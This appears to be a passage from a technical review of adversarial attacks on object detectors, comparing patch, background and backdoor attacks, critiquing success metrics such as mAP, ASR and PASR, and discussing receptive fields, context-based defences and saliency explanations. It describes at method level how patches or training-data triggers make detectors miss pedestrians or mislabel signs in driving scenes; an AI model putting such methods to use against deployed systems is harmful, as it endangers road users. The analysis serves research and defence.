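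Cao and colleagues argue that mAP and ASR overestimate attacks for this reason. The same thing can happen with a single box that covers only someone's upper body. They propose a stricter measure, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR). A person with true box b counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches b:

hidden(b) = 1 if IoU(b, d) = 0 for every predicted box d, and 0 otherwise

PASR = (images with at least one hidden person) / (all images tested)

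The test leaves out images in which the detector found nobody before the attack. Under PASR, the attack that produced the two half-sized boxes is a failure.

The claim that a car would still brake is plausible, but Cao and colleagues didn't test it with a braking system. They support it by citing safety rules that treat any missed pedestrian as a failure. Their closest experiment to real driving used a phone in a car that approached a standing person at about 7 km/h. The longest run of frames with no detection lasted 2.3 seconds with their own printed patch on the person's chest, and at most 0.4 seconds with three older patches.

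### The same patches under three measures

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues used 11 detectors, which were Faster R-CNN, SSD, a transformer and eight versions of YOLO. They tested on nine datasets, seven of them from driving, with 194 to 7,804 images each. They trained each of their own patches on a single detector, using low-resolution photographs of people, then pasted it onto every person in the test images.

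The table shows average results over eight datasets for four patches tested on Faster R-CNN. AdvTshirt is a pattern designed for clothing, T-SEA is an earlier attack built to transfer between detectors, and P³A is Cao and colleagues' own. All three were trained on YOLO v2. A lower mAP or a higher ASR or PASR means a stronger attack.

| Patch | mAP | ASR (%) | PASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 82.5 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
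| AdvTshirt | 62.9 | 36.5 | 44.9 |
| T-SEA | 53.4 | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| P³A | 27.0 | 52.6 | 47.5 |

T-SEA clearly lowers mAP more than AdvTshirt does, but its PASR is barely better than a random pattern's. P³A lowers mAP about twice as much as AdvTshirt, but its PASR is less than three points higher. This is most likely because T-SEA and P³A often break a person's box into pieces or shift it, which lowers mAP without hiding the person.

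The random-pattern baseline makes Faster R-CNN miss 17% of the people it would otherwise find, simply because any patch covers part of the person. About half of T-SEA's 32% could therefore be ordinary occlusion.

Cao and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation for the fragments. Most patch attacks lower only confidence scores, and they mainly affect the boxes that fit the person well. Once those boxes fall below the threshold, looser ones can survive NMS, as box B did when the attack lowered only box A's score. P³A therefore minimises the product of objectness, class score and IoU. In a pilot experiment, targeting IoU alone brought it down to about 0.6, but the confidence stayed high and the detector still found the person.

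Even P³A sometimes leaves one box on the head and another over the patch and lower body. Cao and colleagues suggest that the patch may have come to resemble a head. If so, the detector is finding an extra head in the wrong place rather than failing to detect a person. They don't test this, and none of the three measures could confirm it.

P³A's own ranking also depends on the measure. On a set of low-resolution photographs, with patches trained on YOLO v4, P³A had a higher ASR than T-SEA (54.6% against 41.4%) but a lower PASR (17.4% against 23.3%).

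PASR has its own weakness. Its test for whether a person is hidden is strict, but one hidden person is enough for the whole image to count as a success. Suppose every photograph shows five people, and an attack hides each of them with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The ASR is 50%, but the PASR is 97%, the probability that at least one of the five is hidden. Under the definition used for another attack, DPAttack, an image is a success only if every box in it disappears, which gives a rate of 3%. The random pattern in the table probably has a higher PASR than ASR because PASR requires only one hidden person per image.

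PASR can also be too low, because the formula doesn't require the overlapping box to belong to the same person. If the detector no longer draws a box around the woman at the kerb, but the box around the man beside her overlaps the area hers covered by one pixel, she doesn't count as hidden. In a crowd, PASR could miss many real disappearances.

### Low mAP with the objects still visible

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap between mAP and ASR in backdoor attacks. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with the detector's training so that it makes an error whenever an object carries a certain mark, such as a small blue square. An adversarial perturbation leaves the detector unchanged, but researchers score both kinds of attack with the same measures.

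UBA, an earlier backdoor method, is meant to make any marked object disappear. It was originally judged by mAP on images in which every object carried the mark, where a score near zero suggests almost complete success. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated this test, mAP was below 5 on three detectors, but the attack ranged from weak to nearly perfect when measured by ASR. Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 3.75 and an ASR of 44.35%, so it still found more than half of the marked objects. FCOS had an mAP of 4.89 and an ASR of 28.65%, while DINO, a transformer detector, had an mAP of 0.19 and an ASR of 97.88%.

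Dunnett and colleagues inspected the images and often found duplicate boxes on marked objects and "phantom" boxes beside them. They suspect that these appear because UBA sets the width and height of marked objects' true boxes to zero in the training data. The test may also account for part of the gap, because they marked only one object at a time to measure ASR, and a detector may be less affected by one marked object than by a whole scene of them.

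UBA's ASR also uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, so it can count a displaced box as a disappearance, which is the flaw Cao and colleagues describe. If some of UBA's successes were displaced boxes, fewer than 44% of the objects disappeared.

For attacks that relabel objects, researchers usually count a success if the detector reports the attacker's label, even if it also reports the correct one. A driving system that received both labels for a stop sign might still stop. Dunnett and colleagues therefore added the true detection rate, the share of marked objects that the detector still finds under their original label. An older backdoor method, BadDet, had an ASR of 99.45% on FCOS but a true detection rate of 75.94%. Dunnett and colleagues' own method, BadDet+, had almost the same ASR, 99.28%, with a true detection rate of 2.78%.

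### One missing box, several possible causes

Even when an attack removes a box, the success rate doesn't show how. Suppose a pedestrian's only candidate box has an objectness score of 0.9 and a class score of 0.9, so its confidence, the product of the two, is 0.81. The confidence threshold is 0.25. If an attack lowers either score to 0.2 and leaves the other alone, the confidence falls to 0.18 and the box disappears. Lowering both scores to 0.45 also removes the box, because the confidence is then about 0.20. Attacks that work in these different ways could have equal success rates, and a single attack could lower objectness in some photographs and the class score in others.

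This difference, which the attacks' equal success rates don't show, matters for predicting what happens when the detector changes. If an engineer retrained only the part of the head that computes objectness, the attack on objectness might stop working, while the attack on the class score would probably work as before.

Recording the two scores separately would help, for detectors that have both, but it wouldn't show why either score fell.

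Knowing which score an attack was trained to lower doesn't tell us why it worked either. T-SEA's loss contains only the objectness score. Yet when Cao and colleagues tested a T-SEA patch trained on YOLO v2 against YOLOv8, which has no objectness score, the ASR was 34.5%. Some of this is probably occlusion, since random patterns had ASRs between 12% and 20% on the eight older detectors. The rest must come from lower class scores or displaced boxes, though the patch was never trained to cause either. Perhaps lowering objectness in YOLO v2 required disrupting features that YOLOv8 also uses to recognise people. That would explain the attack, but the success rate can't show whether it is true.

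### Comparing attacks from different papers

Nguyen and colleagues list many reasons why published results are hard to compare. Researchers attack different detectors and test on full benchmarks, small subsets or private data. Some attack every class, while others attack only people or road signs. The number of queries allowed per image ranges from a handful to 100,000. Even two results for the same architecture may involve different models, because software libraries supply different weights for it and sometimes update them. Nguyen and colleagues don't use the fooling rate (the share of images on which an attack succeeds) in their own evaluation, because the definition of success varies with each paper's goal.

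One study ran five openly available attack methods on the same 5,000 COCO images, against the same copies of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. Each attack could use at most ten queries. Every attack except the two patch attacks, DPatch and DPAttack, was also limited to changing each colour value by at most 10 levels out of 255. The table shows each detector's mAP after each attack.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
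|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 52.8 |
| DPatch | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| DPAttack | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| CAT | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| EBAD, two substitute models | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| TOG, fabricating | 45.0 | 38.3 |
| TOG, vanishing | 40.2 | 32.1 |
| TOG, untargeted | 25.8 | 21.7 |

The untargeted version of TOG did the most damage to both detectors, but it didn't necessarily hide more objects than the vanishing version, which has a different goal. Nguyen and colleagues note that some attacks don't aim to lower mAP, so a small drop may understate how well those attacks met their goals.

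The comparison is also less equal than the shared limits suggest. DPatch normally runs for far more than ten iterations. CAT and EBAD are transfer attacks, but their two substitute models, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, were also the detectors they were attacking. Perturbations can also differ in size under the same budget. EBAD's typically began at the full 10 levels and shrank to about 5 after several iterations. On Faster R-CNN, one query with a single substitute model left an mAP of 44.0, slightly lower than the 45.1 after ten.

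Reported percentages also need checking. The survey says DPAttack lowers YOLOv3's mAP by 22.68%, but a fall from 52.8 to 45.0 is only 14.8%. Dividing the same 7.8-point drop by Faster R-CNN's clean score gives a figure close to 22.68%.

The mix of objects in a dataset can change the result as much as the choice of attack does. Nguyen and colleagues made EBAD perturbations on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, then tested them on other detectors. A version of Faster R-CNN with a different backbone lost 27% of its mAP on small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels) and 13.5% on large ones (over 96 by 96). The same attack would look about twice as strong on a dataset full of distant pedestrians as on one full of large objects. The woman at the kerb, at 60 by 160 pixels, has just enough area to count as large.

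Random noise with the same 10-level limit lowered that detector's overall mAP by 5.3%, compared with 15.1% for the attack. For one version of Grounding DINO, a newer detector trained on both images and text, the losses were 2.5% from noise and 4.1% from the attack. Most of the transfer attack's apparent success on that model could therefore come from adding any noise at all.

### What a success rate can establish

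One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, since it produces an image within the budget on which the detector makes the error. A high success rate shows that the weakness isn't confined to a few unusual photographs. A failed attack doesn't prove that no perturbation within the budget would work, because a better search might have found one. The rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of the tested images that an attacker could exploit within the same budget.

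The bound can be very loose. When Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to attack DETR with perturbations made on DETR itself, DETR's mAP fell by only 8%, the smallest such drop among seven detectors, and they describe it as relatively robust. But AFOG, with a slightly smaller budget and the same number of iterations, lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 4.1, a drop of 90%. The two experiments used different test images and may have scored boxes differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap, so the 8% mostly reflected the limits of EBAD.

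A lower bound also applies only to the error that the measure counts. T-SEA's ASR of 32.4% on Faster R-CNN is a lower bound on how many people a patch can leave without a well-fitting box. Some of those people still have a box over half their body, so we can't conclude that a patch can hide at least 32.4% of people.

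## Why pixels outside an object can erase it

Suppose an attacker puts a patch on the pavement near a woman at the kerb, without covering her, and the detector stops finding her. A person would still see her at once. Part of the explanation is fairly well established. Each feature inside a detector depends on a wide region of the image, and training rewards the detector for using whatever that region contains. Pedestrians tend to appear near kerbs, crossings and parked cars, so a network that uses this context can make fewer errors on its training images than one that uses only the pixels inside the bounding box. Changing the woman's surroundings may therefore change the score the detector gives her.

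### How many features a patch can touch

A patch can affect a feature only if it overlaps that feature's receptive field. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, who used this fact to build a certified defence, give the largest number of features that a patch can touch along one axis of a feature map:

n = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

Here p is the patch's width, r is the receptive field's width, and s is the stride, the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring fields. The brackets mean rounding up. A field touches the patch if its left edge lies in the range from r − 1 pixels left of the patch's first pixel to the patch's last pixel. That range contains p + r − 1 positions, and a new field starts every s pixels.

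In ResNet-50, a common backbone, each feature in the last layer has a receptive field 483 pixels across, and the stride is 32. For a patch 32 pixels wide, the formula gives 514 / 32, or 17 cells after rounding up. Image classifiers usually receive images 224 pixels wide, for which this feature map is only 7 cells across, so the patch touches every cell wherever it is placed. BagNet-17, a network designed to have small receptive fields, has r = 17 and s = 8, so the same patch touches at most 6 of about 26 cells along each axis.

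On the street photograph's grid of 20 by 20 cells, a 32-pixel square of pavement could affect a block of up to 17 by 17 cells, or 289 of the 400. If the square is near the woman, that block will include all ten of her cells.

However, a patch near the edge of a feature's receptive field has much less influence on the feature than one at the centre. Consider a row of pixels that passes through two convolutional layers, each of which combines three neighbouring values. Each output value then depends on five pixels, but the middle pixel contributes three times, the pixels beside it twice and the outermost pixels once. With three layers, the counts are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. Xiang and colleagues point out that the gap between centre and edge grows exponentially as layers are added.

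A patch's position seems to matter in practice. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tested classifiers by pasting ten ready-made patches at every second pixel position across 50,000 images. Some positions were consistently more damaging than others. Receptive field size alone wouldn't predict this for a network like ResNet-50, because every feature's receptive field covers the whole of so small an image.

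### Corrupted features and very large values

Xiang and colleagues also investigated why patches work so well on classifiers. They attacked ResNet-50 with square patches about 39 pixels wide, covering 3% of the image. A ResNet classifier averages the features from all its cells and then computes the class scores. Both steps are linear, so computing class scores for each cell and then averaging them gives the same result. The researchers could therefore see what each cell contributed.

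On ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, the share of cells favouring a wrong class rose from 15.3% before the attack to 56.4% afterwards, so the patch changed the outcome in many cells that it didn't cover. The network misclassified 99.1% of the images even though about 44% of the cells still favoured the correct class.

The sizes of the scores help explain this. On ImageNet, the patches tended to produce extremely large scores for the wrong class in some cells, and a few such values can dominate an average. If 45 of 49 cells favour the correct class by 2 points each and the other four favour a wrong class by 30 points each, the wrong class wins by 120 points to 90.

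The finding about corrupted cells should carry over to detectors, since many of them use the same backbones. The finding about large values carries over less directly, because a detector computes the woman's score mainly from the features at her position instead of averaging the whole map into one label. An attacker who creates very large values under a patch on the pavement may get a false box there, but the woman's box will disappear only if the disturbance reaches her cells. Large values might still help it reach them, because each convolutional layer also computes weighted sums. Xiang and colleagues tested only classifiers, so this remains a guess.

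### A patch in the corner

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) provide the clearest evidence that detectors have this weakness in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They attacked YOLOv2 with a 100 by 100 pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416 by 416 pixel images, covering just under 6% of the area. For each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, they kept only the images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. The attack lowered the class probability at the objects' true positions and left objectness alone.

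Saha and colleagues also removed any false boxes overlapping the patch before calculating mAP, so that the patch couldn't lower the score just by attracting such boxes. With a separate patch for each image, mAP fell from 76.0 to 55.4. A white patch, a patch of random noise and a patch showing an unrelated object all left it between 75.9 and 76.3. Patches trained once per class and then tested on new images were almost as effective, lowering mAP from 76.9 to 56.2. On driving photographs from the KITTI dataset, such patches reduced average precision from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

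A corner patch that targeted objectness instead of class probability also reduced mAP, to 58.5. Saha and colleagues also tried to use a corner patch to make YOLOv2 relabel every object as a class they chose. When they scored the output as if these false labels were correct, mAP rose from 0 to 18.6. An object's surroundings therefore seem to influence both whether the detector reports it and which class it assigns.

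The damage varied a lot between classes. With per-image patches, average precision fell by about 35 points for trains and 34 for aeroplanes, but by only 16 for people and 5 for dining tables. A white patch covering the same area had almost no effect, so the drop for aeroplanes probably wasn't caused just by hiding sky that helps to identify them. Trains and aeroplanes may also fill more of the picture, which would bring them closer to the corner, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of object size and background.

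### Training a detector to rely less on context

If the detector's use of context makes the attack possible, limiting that use should weaken the attack. Saha and colleagues tried three ways to limit it.

Their main method, Grad-Defense, adds a term to the training loss. For each detected box, it measures how sensitive the confidence y is to the activations A in an intermediate layer, adds up the sensitivities over all channels k at each cell (i, j), and divides by the total:

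β_ij = Σ_k |∂y / ∂A_ij^k|

β̂_ij = β_ij / Σ β_ij

L = −Σ_{(i,j) in box} β̂_ij

The loss is −0.7 if 70% of the sensitivity lies inside the box, and reaches its minimum of −1 if all of it does. Training therefore pushes the detector to rely on the object itself, regardless of the object's size.

Another method, from Saha and colleagues, cuts objects out of some training images and pastes them into others, so that the surroundings become a less reliable guide to the objects. They also built a version of YOLOv2 whose later layers used filters only one cell wide, which sharply limits the receptive field. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on images that contained adversarial patches. The table shows mAP with the class-specific patches, for which they attacked each model separately.

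| Model | Clean | Attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Trained on patched images | 70.5 | 50.5 | 20.0 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 |
| Trained on pasted objects | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
| One-cell filters | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0.0 |

This is unusually good evidence because Saha and colleagues changed the suspected cause and the effect changed with it. All three models with less access to context lost less accuracy under attack, and the model with the strictest limit on context lost none. Training on patched images is a useful control because it lowered clean accuracy by six points but hardly changed the drop under attack, so a less accurate detector isn't automatically less vulnerable.

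Grad-Defense lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, which suggests that much of YOLOv2's sensitivity to context wasn't helping it on this benchmark. The other two methods lowered accuracy by 11 and 17 points, but those drops don't measure the value of context, because the methods also affect accuracy in other ways. Pasted objects make the training images less like the test images, and one-cell filters reduce the network's capacity and make large objects harder to recognise.

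Grad-Defense still lost 11 points to the attack. One likely reason is that its penalty applies to gradients on training images, which describe only the effects of small changes. A patch can change pixels by any amount, so a feature with little sensitivity to the corner of a clean image may still respond to a corner full of extreme values.

### Replacing the whole background

In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) let the attacker change much more of the image. They kept the objects' own pixels and replaced everything else with a single pattern, trained to lower the confidence and size of all detected boxes. They tested the pattern on 19 detectors with COCO images they had not used to train it.

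YOLOv5x had an mAP of 0.689 (out of 1, with an IoU threshold of 0.5) on the clean images, 0.593 with a background of random noise, and 0.261 with the adversarial background. Noise also removes the street, the sky and the furniture, so losing the normal surroundings accounts for less than a quarter of the drop, and most of it came from the particular adversarial pattern.

The attack often failed on objects surrounded by other objects, such as a phone held in front of people, passengers in a bus or items scattered on a table. Lian and colleagues don't explain why, but the attacker couldn't alter the neighbouring objects, so the nearest altered pixels were further from the target. That would fit with pixels near the centre of a receptive field having the most influence. The neighbouring objects may also have given the detector useful context.

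In Lian and colleagues' tests, patterns trained on one kind of detector lowered the scores of other kinds only slightly more than noise did. The pattern trained on YOLOv5x lowered the score of Cascade R-CNN, a detector that refines its boxes in several stages, to 0.454, while noise alone lowered it to 0.480. On the closely related YOLOv5l, the same pattern lowered the score to 0.472, compared with 0.571 for noise. The background can influence all these detectors, but they don't respond much to the same backgrounds, so the transfer results give only limited support to the paper's conclusion that the networks share a general weakness.

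### When context exposes an attack

Surroundings can also help reveal an attack. If an attack makes a detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the crossing and the stop line are still there and don't fit the new label. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used such inconsistencies to detect attacks on Faster R-CNN. Its system connects every proposed region to every other region and to the whole scene. For each class, a small network learns to reconstruct the usual combination of a region's features and its relations to the rest of the image. A large reconstruction error suggests that the label is false.

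In most tests, the method achieved an ROC-AUC above 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen perturbed region had a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one more than 95% of the time. A method that ignored context scored considerably lower.

These attackers perturbed only a single object or a single region of background, so this result doesn't clearly support the idea that attacks work by disrupting context. If the label no longer fits the scene, other parts of the detector's features must still hold information about the true scene. Faster R-CNN didn't use that information well enough to correct the mistake. The reconstruction also includes the region's own features, so some attacks may have been detected because of the region's unusual appearance rather than its context.

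Other attacks exploit relations between objects. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that finds "helper" objects that often appear with the target and perturbs their labels too, which raises its success rate. Two other attacks choose false labels that commonly occur together, so that a consistency check finds no mismatch.

### The same reach with a different pattern

Receptive fields explain how a patch in the corner can influence a distant object, but not why some patterns succeed and others fail. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, the white, random and adversarial patches covered the same pixels, and so overlapped the same receptive fields, but only the adversarial patch had any effect.

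Patch size supports the same conclusion. A 50-by-50-pixel patch lowered mAP by only 2.3 points, while the full-sized patch lowered it by 20.6. According to Saha and colleagues, the receptive fields in YOLOv2's final layer span the whole image, so both patches can reach every cell. The larger patch differs in giving the attacker more pixels to control.

Blurring changes a patch's pattern without moving the patch. When Saha and colleagues blurred the attacked images, mAP recovered from 56.2 to 71.5, so the original patches must have depended on fine detail. But when they included the blur in the attacker's training, the new patches lowered mAP to 53.3, which shows that patches can work without fine detail. Explaining why patches work would require finding what the two kinds have in common inside the network.

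Some attacks that seem to work from anywhere may not need to affect distant objects. *DPatch* (2018) describes the effect of its patch as independent of location, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the patch worked better when placed where there were objects. One possible explanation is that DPatch lowers mAP partly by attracting boxes to itself, which it can do in any position without affecting distant objects. Saha and colleagues excluded boxes attracted by the patch for this reason.

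### Are two-stage detectors harder to attack?

If large receptive fields make a detector vulnerable, detectors with smaller ones should resist local perturbations better. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is one reason two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage detectors, a finding they credit to Wu, Dai and Xia's *DPAttack* (2020). They argue that features in Faster R-CNN have smaller receptive fields than those in YOLOv4.

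The evidence for the finding is mixed. In Nguyen and colleagues' own test of DPAttack, Faster R-CNN lost 20% of its mAP and YOLOv3 lost only 15%. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) also reports that, under a strict criterion, its patches suppressed 89.7% of detections by Faster R-CNN and 77.5% by the one-stage YOLOv5. With an adversarial background, Cascade R-CNN lost 35% of its mAP and YOLOv5x lost 62%, but the one-stage detector RetinaNet lost only 34%, so the number of stages doesn't explain these differences. Lian and colleagues took the YOLO models from a different software library than the other detectors, so differences in training may have contributed.

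When Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD with the target's own gradients, Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, lost 17% of its mAP, while RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, lost 27%. Both have a ResNet-50 backbone, so the backbone's receptive field is unlikely to explain the difference. EBAD perturbs the whole image, including the objects, and DPAttack puts its pattern on the objects, so neither attack tests whether a detector resists changes made away from them.

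Receptive field size depends on the backbone as well as the number of stages. The 228-pixel fields in Ren and colleagues' version of Faster R-CNN are less than half as wide as those in the last layer of ResNet-50. A fair test would keep the backbone and the training data the same, put patches at several distances from each object, and compare one-stage and two-stage detectors at each distance.

### Detectors with global attention

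DETR's global attention lets a distant patch influence the woman's cells in a single step, and this influence doesn't have to fade with distance as it does in a stack of convolutions. If reach were all that mattered, DETR should be especially easy to attack with distant patches.

*Give Me Your Attention* comes closest to testing this. Lovisotto and colleagues centred their patch 80 pixels from the top and left edges of the image, where it would not overlap most objects, and tried to make DETR classify everything as background. They tested three patch sizes on four versions of DETR. Drawing attention to the patch in the first encoder layer usually did considerably more damage than attacking the class scores. They chose the first layer because they suspect that large activations from the convolutional backbone make the transition to the transformer brittle. This would resemble the effect of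 large values that Xiang and colleagues found in classifiers, since attention also computes a weighted average.

Other results suggest that global attention doesn't make a detector easier to attack in general. The black-box patches that suppressed 89.7% of detections on Faster R-CNN suppressed only 59.1% on YOLOS, which is built almost entirely from attention layers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, though, because it wasn't limited to patches away from the objects.

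On detectors with deformable attention, an attacker first has to redirect the sampling towards the patch. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023), an earlier account of the two-patch attack by Alam et al., compares patches that only redirect attention with patches that also attack the detector's output. Redirecting attention alone could be enough, but it required larger patches. Smaller patches were enough when the loss included both goals, so here too the patch's content matters as well as whether the detector samples it.

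None of these experiments shows that the patch disrupts detection of the object through attention. DETR usually has a ResNet backbone, and with ResNet-50 a patch on the pavement can alter the woman's cells before the first attention layer. An experimenter could tell the two routes apart by preventing every query from attending to the cells under the patch and checking whether the woman's box came back.

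## Finding the pixels that cause a detection

In most detectors, nearly every pixel could affect the woman's box, so receptive fields don't show which ones the detector relied on in this photograph. Researchers have tried to identify those pixels in two ways. A saliency map scores every pixel for its importance to the output. A minimal sufficient pixel set (MSPS) is a smallest set of pixels that still produces the detection when all others are masked. Attackers have used both to guide their attacks, and their results help test these explanations, since changing pixels that matter should change the output.

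### Saliency maps for detectors

The quickest maps use gradients. One such map plots the size of the gradient of the woman's class score at each pixel. Another common method, Grad-CAM, weights the activations of one internal layer by their gradients and adds them up into a coarser map. Both methods come from image classification and don't fit detectors well. In YOLOv3, a single feature map holds many detections, so Grad-CAM highlights every object of a similar class instead of only the one being explained.

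Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues introduced D-RISE in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020). The method needs only the detector's outputs and adapts one for classifiers from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). D-RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image and records how closely the detector's outputs still match the original detection. Each mask starts as a 16 by 16 grid whose cells are on or off with equal probability. D-RISE enlarges the grid to the size of the image, smooths the edges, shifts it by a random amount and blacks out the image where the cells are off.

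The detector then processes 5,000 masked copies. For each copy, D-RISE finds the candidate that most resembles the original detection, using a product of three terms:

s = IoU(original box, new box) × cos(original class scores, new class scores) × new objectness

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of class scores have the same proportions. Suppose the best candidate for the woman on one masked copy has an IoU of 0.8 with her original box, a cosine of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7. That mask gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.50. If another mask hides her legs and the best remaining candidate scores 0.1, its weight is 0.1. The saliency map is the weighted sum of all the masks, so a pixel scores highly if it tends to be visible when the detector still finds the woman.

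The map is slow to compute and fairly coarse. On the graphics card that Petsiuk and colleagues used, 5,000 masks took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. On the street photograph, each grid cell would be 40 pixels wide, and the woman is only 60.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared the maps on YOLOv3's detections in COCO. The highest-scoring pixel lay within the object's outline for 85% of detections with D-RISE, 52% with plain gradients and 42% with Grad-CAM. This test assumes that detectors use only the object's pixels, which, as they point out, isn't always true. D-RISE maps for sinks often highlight the tap above, which COCO's annotators left out of the box. Another test avoids that assumption by deleting pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the detection disappears. D-RISE and plain gradients scored almost the same, at 0.044 and 0.046, where lower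 is better.

More convincing evidence comes from an experiment where the researchers knew part of the answer beforehand. They trained YOLOv3 on images in which every fire hydrant and stop sign had a coloured dot at a corner of its bounding box. When they moved the dot at test time, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was none, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot.

D-RISE can also produce a map for an object that the detector missed, because the user can supply any box and label. In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack, but the map still highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that in such cases the detector had useful evidence but lost the object later, for example during NMS. Someone could run the same check on the woman's old box after an attack erased it. If the map still highlighted her coat and legs, the attack probably left some of the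 evidence for her intact.

### How saliency maps can mislead

A map may look plausible but depend little on what the network has learned. Petsiuk and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who replaced the trained weights of classifiers with random ones and found that the maps from some widely used methods hardly changed. These maps can look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, which highlights the outlines of objects without any training. D-RISE passed the same test because its maps became unintelligible when the weights were randomized.

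An attack can also change either the map or the prediction without changing the other. *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack of each kind. When only the prediction changes, comparing the maps for the clean and perturbed images would reveal nothing.

Finally, a gradient map shows the detector's response to tiny pixel changes, while D-RISE shows the effect of hiding large regions. The two can therefore disagree about the pavement under the woman's feet without either being wrong.

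### An attack on the map itself

Chen and colleagues noticed that different detectors give similar maps for the same image. They reasoned that a perturbation that destroys one detector's map should also work on other detectors, so they built RAD, an attack that creates such perturbations.

RAD maps the pixels behind a detection using relevance propagation, which starts from the class probabilities of the chosen boxes and works back to the pixels. At each layer, a unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance. RAD then calculates the gradient of the resulting map and uses it to change the image so that the map is suppressed, whereas DAG and similar attacks lower the scores directly.

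Chen and colleagues used YOLOv3 to make perturbations for 5,000 COCO images, with a limit of 16 levels and ten iterations, and tested them on eight other detectors. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 40.7 to 17.0. DAG perturbations made on the same YOLOv3 lowered it to 23.4, and strong random noise lowered it to 31.6. In the results table, mAP more than halved on only six of the eight detectors, not on all eight as stated in the abstract. EfficientDet was the most accurate detector, and its mAP fell from 53.9 to 35.0.

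The map explains only part of RAD's advantage. RAD also averages its gradients over several darkened copies of the image, a technique others developed to help attacks on classifiers transfer. Without the averaging, Faster R-CNN's mAP under RAD was 20.5, so the averaging accounts for more than half of RAD's 6.4-point lead over DAG.

Chen and colleagues say that the attack transfers because it destroys something the detectors have in common. They may be right, but the collapse of the map is weak evidence for this. The map starts from the predicted probabilities, so a perturbation that drives them towards zero will shrink the map too. The collapse could therefore be a result of the failed detection, not its cause. On YOLOv3 itself, suppressing the map with RAD did no more damage than attacking the scores with DAG. The mAP was 0.7 under RAD and 0.6 under DAG.

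### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

A saliency map ranks the pixels but doesn't show how many of them the detector needs. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, introduced a tool called ReX that answers this by testing sets of pixels on the model. Let x_S be a copy of the image x in which the pixels in S keep their values and all others take a fixed masking value, such as black. S is an MSPS for the output of a network N if

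N(x_S) = N(x), and N(x_T) ≠ N(x) for every T that leaves out at least one pixel of S and adds none

Chockler and colleagues base this on a theory of causation in which something is a cause if intervening on it changes the outcome. They intervene by masking pixels. Their causal model has only pixels and an output, and they treat the whole network as a single step between them.

For example, an image might have four pixels, a, b, c and d, and the detector might return a box if a and b are both visible or if c is visible. The image would then have two MSPSs, {a, b} and {c}. The set {a, b, d} is also sufficient but not minimal, because d can be left out. A pixel's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest MSPS that contains it, so c has a responsibility of 1, and a and b have 1/2 each. Pixel d has 0 because no MSPS contains it.

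Finding this out for four pixels takes at most 16 tests. The street photograph has 409,600 pixels, and so 2^409,600 possible sets of pixels, so ReX has to approximate. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles and queries the model with every combination of them visible. Suppose one rectangle holds the woman's head and coat, another holds her legs and the kerb, and the model detects her only when both are visible. Each then has a responsibility of 1/2, and ReX discards the other two. It cuts the upper rectangle into four while keeping the lower one visible, then does the reverse. It repeats this process until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all four pieces have the same responsibility.

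Because the result depends on where the first cuts fall, ReX repeats the procedure from 20 random starts and averages the responsibilities. It then masks the whole image and restores pixels one at a time, from highest responsibility to lowest, until the original output returns. ReX reports the restored pixels as the MSPS.

The reported set is always sufficient, but it may not be minimal. In the tiny example, suppose errors in the averages put the pixels in the order a, d, b, c. ReX would restore a, d and b before the box returned, so it would report {a, b, d} even though d does nothing.

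Chockler and colleagues found sets of pixels that were enough on their own to produce a classifier's label. The sets averaged 3% to 4% of the image for ResNet-50, depending on the dataset, and 14% to 22% for a vision transformer. An image can have several such sets, and the researchers found four separate ones in a photograph of a starfish. In a photograph of a bus, the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus", but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

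In *You Only Explain Once*, Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023) adapted ReX to detectors. They tested masks for all the objects in an image at once, which reduced the queries to YOLO for ten objects from 2,071 to 271. For one person, the set of pixels sufficient for detection was a foot. They searched only inside each object's box, and called it a "non-controversial assumption" that a good explanation should lie there.

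### From a pixel set to an attack

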